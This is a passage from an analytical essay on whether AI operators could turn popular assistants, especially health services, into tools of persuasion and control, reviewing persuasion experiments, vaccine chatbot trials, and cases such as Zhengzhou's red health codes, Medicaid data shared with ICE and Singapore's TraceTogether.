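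Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), argues that such campaigns can backfire because Americans see them as foreign attempts to regulate American companies. He recommends that middle powers invest in their own resilience. But he also says that a country with leading AI companies can tax them and redistribute the money, while a middle power could do little if income flowed from its workers to American laboratories. He thereby concedes much of the fourth premise, because a middle power that can't recover the money will probably also struggle to discipline the firm.

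Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan for the kind of abuse that matters most here. Heads of government would hold an urgent summit over a pandemic engineered with AI, but not over a new line in a table of permissions, and by the time people noticed the effects of that change they might have lost the means to object. However, Leicht's obstacles are greatest for treaties about building advanced models. A few neighbouring states could agree to inspect one another's health assistants without access to any model's weights, and could start without the United States signing. They would still depend on foreign chips and models, so the United States could make the arrangement difficult, but it would have less reason to.

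Leicht does not dismiss all coordination in advance either. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* in August 2026, he discussed why a pause in AI development wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

### Doubts about mass persuasion

People have feared mass persuasion many times before. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had increased popcorn sales at a cinema by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice. The claim caused an outcry, but others could not reproduce the result, and Vicary later admitted that he had too little data to support it.

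The best-known recent scare concerned Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that only about 270,000 people took. Its executives boasted that psychological profiles helped them sway voters, and when newspapers exposed the data harvesting in 2018, many people concluded that the firm had swung the election. Britain's data protection regulator examined the company's servers and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that some of the company's own staff had doubted how well they worked. Although the company did breach users' privacy, its claims about influencing voters seem to have been largely a sales pitch.

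The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are fairly good at rejecting messages that clash with what they already believe, so propaganda works mainly on those who half agree with it. He, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay applied similar reasoning to AI in 2023. They argued that producing more false stories should make little difference, because most people choose to read other things and those who want false stories can already find more than they could ever read.

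These sceptics can grant that an operator has a channel to most of a population. They challenge the second premise by doubting that the channel is much use to somebody who wants control, and the third by doubting that people are stuck with a service they can ignore or switch away from.

A health assistant is a harder case for the sceptics than a political advertisement, because the patient has asked the question and has good reason to trust the answer. Trials of conversational AI test this better than the history of advertising does. Even if persuasion proves weak, most of the imagined ministry's powers don't depend on it. Three extra points on a waiting list change when people get their operations, whatever they believe. The Cambridge Analytica affair is awkward for the sceptics in this respect too, since people took a personality quiz and data about them and their friends ended up with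 a presidential campaign.

### The cost of delay

The other reason to doubt the case is that people can die if caution delays useful medical AI. This risk depends on whether AI is good at medicine, how bad care is without it, and whether oversight would delay its use.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. The researchers compared it with generalist doctors on simulated cases, starting from the patient's first complaint. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the doctors, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The tests that MAI-DxO ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much, according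 to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

The doctors worked alone, but hospitals would normally give cases this hard to specialists or a team. Most of the system's advantage came from the general-purpose model inside it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt, and Microsoft's coordination added about four percentage points, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports. The coordination made no significant difference on the emergency cases. This is mildly good news for people who want to disperse AI, because a hospital could get most of the benefit without buying Microsoft's system.

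Microsoft has an interest in the result. In *Our values in operation*, Microsoft AI says it looks forward to improving the company's Copilot Health service with a model it is building with the Mayo Clinic. But a separate study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, which used real patients' records, supports the result. An older OpenAI model read the triage notes from 76 cases at a Boston emergency department. It reached the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of them, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* (2026). The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

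Many patients have no doctor to compare with AI. In *The Risk of Standing Still*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues (2026) report that 8 million people die each year in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people. To match the average rate in rich countries, it would need over 5,000, and no training programme will produce that many soon.

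Agarwal and colleagues argue that regulators examine the risks of a new tool closely but treat doing nothing as if it were safe. Doctors, by contrast, prescribe chemotherapy even though it is poisonous, because it is often better than leaving cancer untreated. Agarwal and colleagues want regulators to compare each tool with the care that patients get now, and to scrutinise a scheduling program less than a system that makes diagnoses. They add that delay doesn't keep AI out of medicine, because patients turn to consumer chatbots instead and governments lose the chance to shape what happens. A public service that is slow to adopt AI could therefore strengthen the private companies that run those chatbots.

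The 8 million deaths measure how much is wrong with health care, though, not how much of it AI could fix. Some clinics lack reliable electricity, and medical AI doesn't always work. Agarwal and colleagues cite a system in San Diego that monitored patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and cut deaths in hospital by 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), cite another sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases, so a hospital can't know whether its tool works unless somebody checks.

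The paper also defines risk by how likely an adverse event is, how severe it would be, and whether anyone would catch it in time. It recommends strong data protection, but its method of scoring tools does not account for an operator deliberately misusing one that works. Its authors thank people from two investment firms' organisations and the software company ServiceNow for their comments. The institute's largest donor has been the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle. Oracle sells medical records systems and is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

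Delay is a serious objection to cross-border institutions that must approve AI systems in advance, but a weak one to institutions that inspect them after launch. Suppose the assistant in the imagined country would prevent 2,000 deaths a year. A six-month wait for an international licence would then mean about 1,000 preventable deaths, and anyone who wants to require a licence should have to say what the country gets in return. Inspectors who read the access log and the scoring formula after the launch would not delay anyone's treatment. Agarwal and colleagues themselves favour regulators at arm's length from government and close monitoring of tools already in use.

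### Where the three positions disagree

Much of the dispute is about five questions that evidence can help answer. The entries below simplify the positions, and some people hold parts of more than one.

| Question | For cross-border institutions | For national checks and dispersed AI | Danger overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI change what large numbers of people believe and do? | Yes, enough to matter | Probably, so no single operator should own the channel | Not much, because people resist and choose their sources |
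| Do operators turn health systems to control? | They can, with little visible change | They can, but resilient services limit the damage | Too rarely to justify delaying care |
| Does influence gather in few hands and stay there? | Yes, and it may become entrenched | It is gathering, but rivals and open models can reverse it | No, because users can switch |
| Can national law restrain operators? | Often not, if the firm is foreign or the government is the abuser | Yes, if countries reform their institutions | Yes, with rules in proportion to the risk |
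| Can shared institutions bind firms and governments safely? | Yes, if states build them early | Unlikely before a crisis, and they may concentrate power themselves | Perhaps, but they could cost lives by slowing useful services |

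## Can AI change what large numbers of people believe and do?

Reaching most of a population is worth little to an operator if its messages don't change what people think or do. Sceptics believe that mass persuasion mostly fails, and a good deal of historical evidence supports them. But researchers have now tested directly whether conversational AI can persuade people, in experiments with well over 100,000 participants, mostly about politics and vaccines.

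In nearly all of these experiments, researchers randomly assign some people to chat with an AI model instructed to argue for something, and others to a control group that does something else, such as chatting about an unrelated subject. Everyone then rates their agreement with, say, a policy from 0 to 100. If the average is 50 in the control group and 60 among those who talked to the AI, the effect is 10 percentage points. The average could rise by that much if everyone warmed to the policy a little, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 points means ten extra signatures for every hundred people.

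### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these projects, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Across the versions of AI tested, the conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points. Talking to one model changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for another model the difference was 52%.

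The researchers wanted to know what makes a model persuasive, partly because the companies with the biggest data centres would have a large advantage if size mattered most. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Post-training (the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text) could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

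Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would shift people's opinions, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a free model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. So a small group with little money could probably build a persuasive chatbot, but they would still have to get people to talk to it.

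Personalisation had a small effect, much smaller than many people had feared. Giving the model details about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. This is mildly reassuring, because medical records might not make an operator's arguments much stronger. However, the researchers did not test medical histories, and a woman whose mother died of cancer might respond differently to an argument that mentions the death. The operator could still use the records to choose whom to approach.

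The most effective instruction, to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it also lowered accuracy. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

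The false claims seem more like a by-product of making so many claims at once than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An operator that trains an assistant to promote something could therefore mislead people without intending to.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people unusually good at arguing, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose which policies to argue for, paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The debaters moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters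 did.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters had been writing about 54 words in a minute and a half. The coached debaters drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes mostly from the quantity of information it can produce.

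These results are some evidence against the view that people are good at rejecting messages that clash with what they already believe. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

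The sceptics have a stronger case on how long the effects last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had taken part in the opinion experiments five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the *Science* project, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A single conversation therefore seems to shift people's opinions substantially, and although most of the shift fades within a year, it lasts long enough to matter in an election or referendum a week later.

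### From opinions to actions

An operator who wants power usually needs people to do more than agree with a statement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

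AI can also persuade people to donate money, at least in small amounts. The last of the experiments with human persuaders compared the AI with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

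The petition experiments found no sign that the AIs best at changing minds also collect the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques). With so few combinations to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a study that measures only opinions is a poor guide to which techniques will get people to act.

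The researchers suggest this happened because the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mostly from people who already did. Getting people to act may therefore require little persuasion in the usual sense. An operator might only have to find people already willing to act and prompt them at the right moment. Detailed records would be more useful for that than for winning arguments.

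All of these participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and they were asked to give only a signature or a few pence. The researchers say that higher-stakes behaviour, such as vaccination, needs separate study.

### Vaccines

Getting vaccinated takes more effort than signing a petition, and sometimes costs money. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. The trial involved 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui province. The researchers randomised whole school classes because parents in the same class talk to each other. Parents in 90 classes could use the chatbot for two weeks, while those in another 90 got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

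By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8% in the other group. The relative difference is large, but most of it consists of appointments, which the parents reported themselves. Seventeen girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine. Parents in the chatbot group also got a link every four days reminding them to use the chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of repeatedly reminding them about HPV.

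The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. But 49% of the parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. As with the petitions, the AI seems to have prompted action among people who were already willing.

Many of those parents then faced obstacles that a conversation could not remove. They had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most of them preferred cost $183 a dose and was in short supply. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake* reports that the researchers believe cost, waiting times and uneven access often influence parents more than hesitancy does. If they are right, whoever sets the price and allocates the doses has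 more power over vaccination than whoever writes the chatbot's instructions.

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which compared chatbots with official health material. The researchers randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to receive no message, to read their own government's HPV material for at least three minutes, or to spend at least three minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot used the model's normal style and the other gave shorter, chattier answers. Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. The official material raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), the normal chatbot by 0.48 and the chattier one by 0.33.

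After 45 days, only the official material still had an effect on intentions, and nothing had raised the number of vaccinations that parents reported. Forty-five days is not long to arrange a vaccination, so a small effect on uptake could have come later or gone undetected. But *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 930 of the parents, found that neither the chatbots nor the official material increased clicks on a link to book a vaccine at a pharmacy.

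*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* describes a larger American trial, which recruited 7,368 people in October 2025. They either had unvaccinated children or had no children yet, and none was already strongly inclined to vaccinate. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI about HPV raised their intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised those intentions by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The AI's lead of about two points over the brochure could easily be chance. The AI did produce more changes of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for these only after the trial. They did not measure actual vaccinations.

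The three trials seem inconsistent because their control groups differed. In the American trial, the same conversation had an effect of almost 10 points compared with an unrelated chat, but less than 2 compared with the brochure. The Chinese researchers gave their control group only the usual promotion and found the most impressive result. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," said Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the three-country trial, as quoted by Ian Scheffler in *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*. The time people spend also matters. Sehgal and colleagues point to an earlier trial in which AI beat a CDC brochure by about four points, but people spent an average of twelve minutes with the AI and had to spend only one with the brochure.

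Guntuku is right about a health service deciding whether to buy a chatbot, which should print leaflets if they work as well. But a leaflet's success doesn't make the chatbot less persuasive. To judge the chatbot's influence, we should compare it with whatever a person would have heard otherwise. A mother with a chatbot, a leaflet and a family doctor might be hard to sway. If the chatbot has replaced the other two, its effect is probably closer to the larger figure, which comes from the comparison with an unrelated chat.

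In these trials, the facts also supported the AI's case. An independent model checked all 15,559 claims the AI made in the American trial and found only 0.4% medically inaccurate. The facts would not support an operator who wanted to promote a worse vaccine or keep people away from a good one, and these trials don't show how persuasive the AI would be then.

### How many people a message reaches

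To get from one conversation to a whole population, we also need to know how many people have the conversation. A simple formula is:

people moved = population × share exposed × effect per person

Here, "effect per person" means the extra share of people who act or change sides because they were exposed. The numbers below are invented and describe the imagined country of 30 million people.

| Invented example | Share of population exposed | Extra people moved per 100 exposed | People moved |
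|---|---|---|---|
| A political campaign's chatbot | 0.5% | 10 | 15,000 |
| The campaign's video advertisement | 50% | 0.05 | 7,500 |
| The national health assistant | 60% | 1 | 180,000 |

For the assistant, the calculation is 30,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 180,000 people. The assistant is a tenth as persuasive as the campaign's chatbot, but it persuades twelve times as many people.

Real exposure varies about as widely as it does in the table. Ben Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that the most widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A campaign that wants to persuade many people should therefore usually focus more on how many people see its messages than on how persuasive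 those messages are.

Finding an audience for a chatbot is expensive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one American voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. In the paper's experiments, a chatbot and a video of a person making the case were about equally persuasive. On one immigration question, each raised support by about 13 points immediately, with about 5 points remaining five weeks later.

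For the advertisements, they started with a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. Because people pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid survey, they assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would remain. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. Including 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one person in 20 changes their mind, that is about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site lowered it to $48.

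The comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect is assumed to survive in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would survive, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer for the advertisements but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, persuading a voter by advertising would cost about $7, a small fraction of the cost with a chatbot. However, the models have improved since then, which favors the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models raised support on the same immigration question by 20 points, against 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. So it's hard to say which method is cheaper.

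It is much clearer that few people used the chatbots. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta's platforms, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots were probably not a substantial threat to democracy for the time being, because campaigns could not get enough people to use them. They added that this could change as more people used AI.

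The operator of a popular AI assistant does not have to buy advertisements or pay anyone, because people already use it. Nearly one in three Americans turns to AI for health information, according to *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. The operator's only expense is the 5 cents per person for running the model, which comes to $1 per persuaded person at the same rate of one in 20.

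A dollar is surely too low for most political purposes. People open a health assistant to ask their own questions, and someone asking about a rash won't spend nine minutes discussing immigration. Many more people therefore use a service than receive any particular message through it, and an assistant that kept changing the subject would soon lose its users.

But on some subjects the users start the conversation. Parents ask about vaccines, and patients ask which clinic to use or whether a drug is worth the money. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a thousand of those 300 million people asks about a certain vaccine in a given week, and that a slanted answer changes what one in a hundred of those who ask does. The operator would change the behavior of 3,000 people a week, or about 150,000 a year if they were all different people. Lack of exposure is a real obstacle for a political campaign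 or a foreign propagandist, who has to find an audience first. It is much less of an obstacle for the company or ministry that runs a service people already use, at least on the subjects they ask it about.

### Slow influence, omissions and defaults

In most of these trials, an AI argued for something in one short conversation with a person who had never talked to that chatbot before. A health assistant might talk to the same person for twenty years. Its influence could build up as the person comes to trust it, or fade after every conversation and remain small.

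*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how trust changes over five conversations. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI before deciding whether to change their answers. For some participants the AI always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't learn the correct answers, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one persuaded them no more often.

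People trusted the AI from the beginning, rather than gradually, and stopped only when they saw that it was wrong. Patients can sometimes see whether medical advice worked, such as when a rash clears up. But a man who takes a pill for ten years to prevent a heart attack will never know whether he would have had one without it. If the results carry over to medicine, the danger is less that trust builds up over the years than that patients seldom see evidence that would correct it. It is very uncertain that they do carry over, because the experiments used puzzles with right answers and the first of the four used 123 students.

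*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. Its 770 Italian participants each talked to one AI model about one subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. The study is a useful record of how people respond to a familiar AI, but it can't show whether deliberate influence builds up over repeated conversations. Every participant had all four conversations, so there is no group without them for comparison, and the models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to promote a fixed position.

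Detecting influence that builds up slowly would take enormous experiments. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied partisan news and found that the effect of one short article or video clip could last for up to a week. They calculated that detecting the accumulated effect of several would take an unrealistic number of participants. The lack of evidence for slow influence is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find enough participants, and could learn things about its own influence that outsiders can't check.

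An assistant can also influence people by leaving something out. In the imagined country, it never mentioned the smelting works to people who lived nearby and had a cough. None of the trials above tested this. They measured what people thought after hearing an argument, whereas the effect of this omission would be that some people never ask for a lung test. Researchers could randomly assign residents to two versions of the assistant, only one of which mentions the works, and count the lung tests in each group a year later. But they would have to withhold information about a possible danger from half of the residents, which few ethics committees would allow.

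Defaults can change what happens without changing anybody's mind. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In a 2001 study, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea looked at an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Of those employees, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of the people hired in the year before the change. That 37-point gap is larger than the effect of any AI conversation described here. Pensions differ from medical records, and many of the employees probably wanted to save anyway. But if a pre-ticked box in a health app worked even half as well, it would help the ministry more than even the most skilled debater could.

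## Do systems built for health care get used for control?

The imagined ministries could search medical records and put conditions on care without persuading anybody. Officials in real countries have done things close to both. Some of these cases ended in disciplinary findings, court orders or answers in parliament, so we can follow them step by step.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese provinces and cities each ran a health code system that showed a color on a person's phone. People needed a green code to enter many buildings. A red code, which was only for people with the virus and their close contacts, kept them out.

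In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Depositors from across China set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand it back. In June many of them found that their health codes had turned red, although they were healthy. The city's disciplinary commission later counted 1,317 depositors given red codes, according to Zhang, in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*. Of these, 446 had already reached the city, and the red codes kept the other 871 from travelling there. Officials responsible for "social control" on the city's COVID task force gave the order, and an official in charge of social stability and the staff who ran the codes helped them.

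The depositors noticed straight away, because each could see the colour on the screen and discuss it with the others. After an outcry, the commission punished at least five people, one of whom lost their job.

Depositors' health codes turned red again a few weeks later. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that on 8 July nine depositors from different provinces said their codes had changed overnight, though none had left their own city. One, a homemaker in Shandong, rang Zhengzhou's hotline and saw her code turn green within minutes. About 400 depositors had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade, while a commentary in the state-run *People's Daily* called for severe punishment. On 10 July, hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes dragged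 many of them away.

None of this took advanced AI. A few employees changed the status of some names in a database, so the case shows only that officials repurposed a health code system. But it is close to the example of the strike organisers, because the officials picked out some 1,300 people and left everybody else's code alone. The system outlasted the officials' exposure and punishment, and lost most of its force only in December 2022, when China abandoned its zero-COVID policy. Members of the same city's Communist Party punished the officials, and it is hard to see who would have done so if the national leadership had wanted the codes red.

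### Medicaid records and deportation

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, holds the records of more than 78 million people in its central databases, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Since at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had publicly promised not to use Medicaid data to find people for deportation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told patients on its website that it used their personal information only to run its health programmes.

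On 10 June 2025, officials at the US health department told CMS to transfer the data, according to a log of federal policy kept by the think tank EPI. The Associated Press first reported the order within days, using internal documents. California and other states sued on 1 July, and on 9 July CMS and ICE signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to the databases.

Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of the suing states' data in August 2025. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he wrote that CMS appeared to have given ICE access to everything it held about every Medicaid patient, including citizens. He called the change a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal". He did not rule that sharing the data was illegal in itself, but objected that the agencies had dropped a promise people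 relied on without considering the consequences, such as patients staying away from Medicaid. The agencies could therefore fix the problem by considering those consequences and publishing their reasons, which they did in November.

Chhabria ruled on 29 December, in a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A federal statute requires any agency that holds information on the identity and location of foreigners to give it to the immigration authorities on request. He therefore let CMS share the citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. He blocked the sharing of all other data from the 22 states that had by then joined the case, including medical records and all data on citizens, because the government could not explain what more it wanted or why. In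 a footnote to the August order, he had already doubted whether CMS could have kept its promise, which patients had relied on for twelve years, against the immigration authorities' wishes.

The ruling was hard to apply because the databases don't group people by the categories it uses. Immigrants without legal status can't enrol in full Medicaid, so their details appear only when a hospital claims for emergency treatment. Hospitals don't have to ask emergency Medicaid patients about their immigration status, and many of these patients are in the country legally. The lawyer Leonardo Cuello told the Association of Health Care Journalists that about half of emergency Medicaid spending goes on childbirth.

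On 7 January 2026, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including people who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (Attorney General of California, 2026) quotes messages in which the government's lawyers told the states in February and March that none of the data had entered the databases that ICE officers use. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May, Chhabria ordered a pause in the sharing itself.

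Then, in July, the government admitted that CMS had sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. A court filing on 16 July showed that ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir, an American data analysis company, over a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instructions, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Although a federal judge had by then ruled against the copies, an ICE official conceded that the agency could not be sure it had found every version of the file.

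Palantir makes a tool for ICE called ELITE. According to a user guide published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, officers can use it to map people they might deport, open a dossier on each one and see a "confidence score" for the person's address. The score draws on data from the health department and other agencies. Medicaid addresses are useful here because patients have a reason to keep them current. The digital rights group EFF, citing 404 Media's reporting, notes that ICE has used the map to find places where many potential targets live. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir also has a $30 million contract with ICE for an AI platform to track immigrants' movements.

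AI seems to do only a small part of ELITE's work. The only AI described in the US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* entry is language models that extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. The department rated the tool as not "high-impact", reasoning that officers review every lead before acting, and this rating exempts it from extra safeguards. Varoon Mathur, a former White House budget office adviser on AI, found the rating "jarring", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It is unclear which Medicaid records went into ELITE. Palantir received the January file, but that doesn't prove that ICE loaded it into the tool. ICE could have used records it received before the first injunction, or records from states that never sued.

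On 3 September 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's). He was sceptical about letting ICE have the data of people who came to the country as children or people with temporary protection because of crises at home. Six days later, Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* that Chhabria had told the two sides to agree on how far the injunction should reach.

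This data sharing is repurposing, because patients gave their addresses to get treatment, but many Americans would not call it abuse. Enforcing immigration law is a legitimate aim, as Chhabria himself wrote, and Congress passed the statute the agencies relied on. The sharing may be keeping people away from doctors. In a survey of immigrant adults by the health research organisation KFF and *The New York Times*, about 14% said they or a relative had avoided medical care since early 2025 because of worries about immigration. That figure covers every such worry, including the fear of meeting agents at the hospital, so the data sharing accounts for only some of it.

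### Contact tracing with and without a central record

Singapore launched an app called TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones that came near each other exchanged codes over Bluetooth, and the health ministry could match the codes to people once a user uploaded them. In June the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that officials would use the data only for contact tracing, according to Mothership (2021). By 21 December more than 70% of people in Singapore were using the app or a token that did the same job. Must Share News' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* suggests that they did so partly out of trust and partly because the government planned to make the app or token compulsory in public places.

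Two weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021) answered for the government in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code empowered them to obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The police had already used it in a murder case, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. Ministers added that the police would keep to very serious crimes. But the Leader of the Opposition's *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)* (2021) records that this limit depended on police discretion and was not in any legislation.

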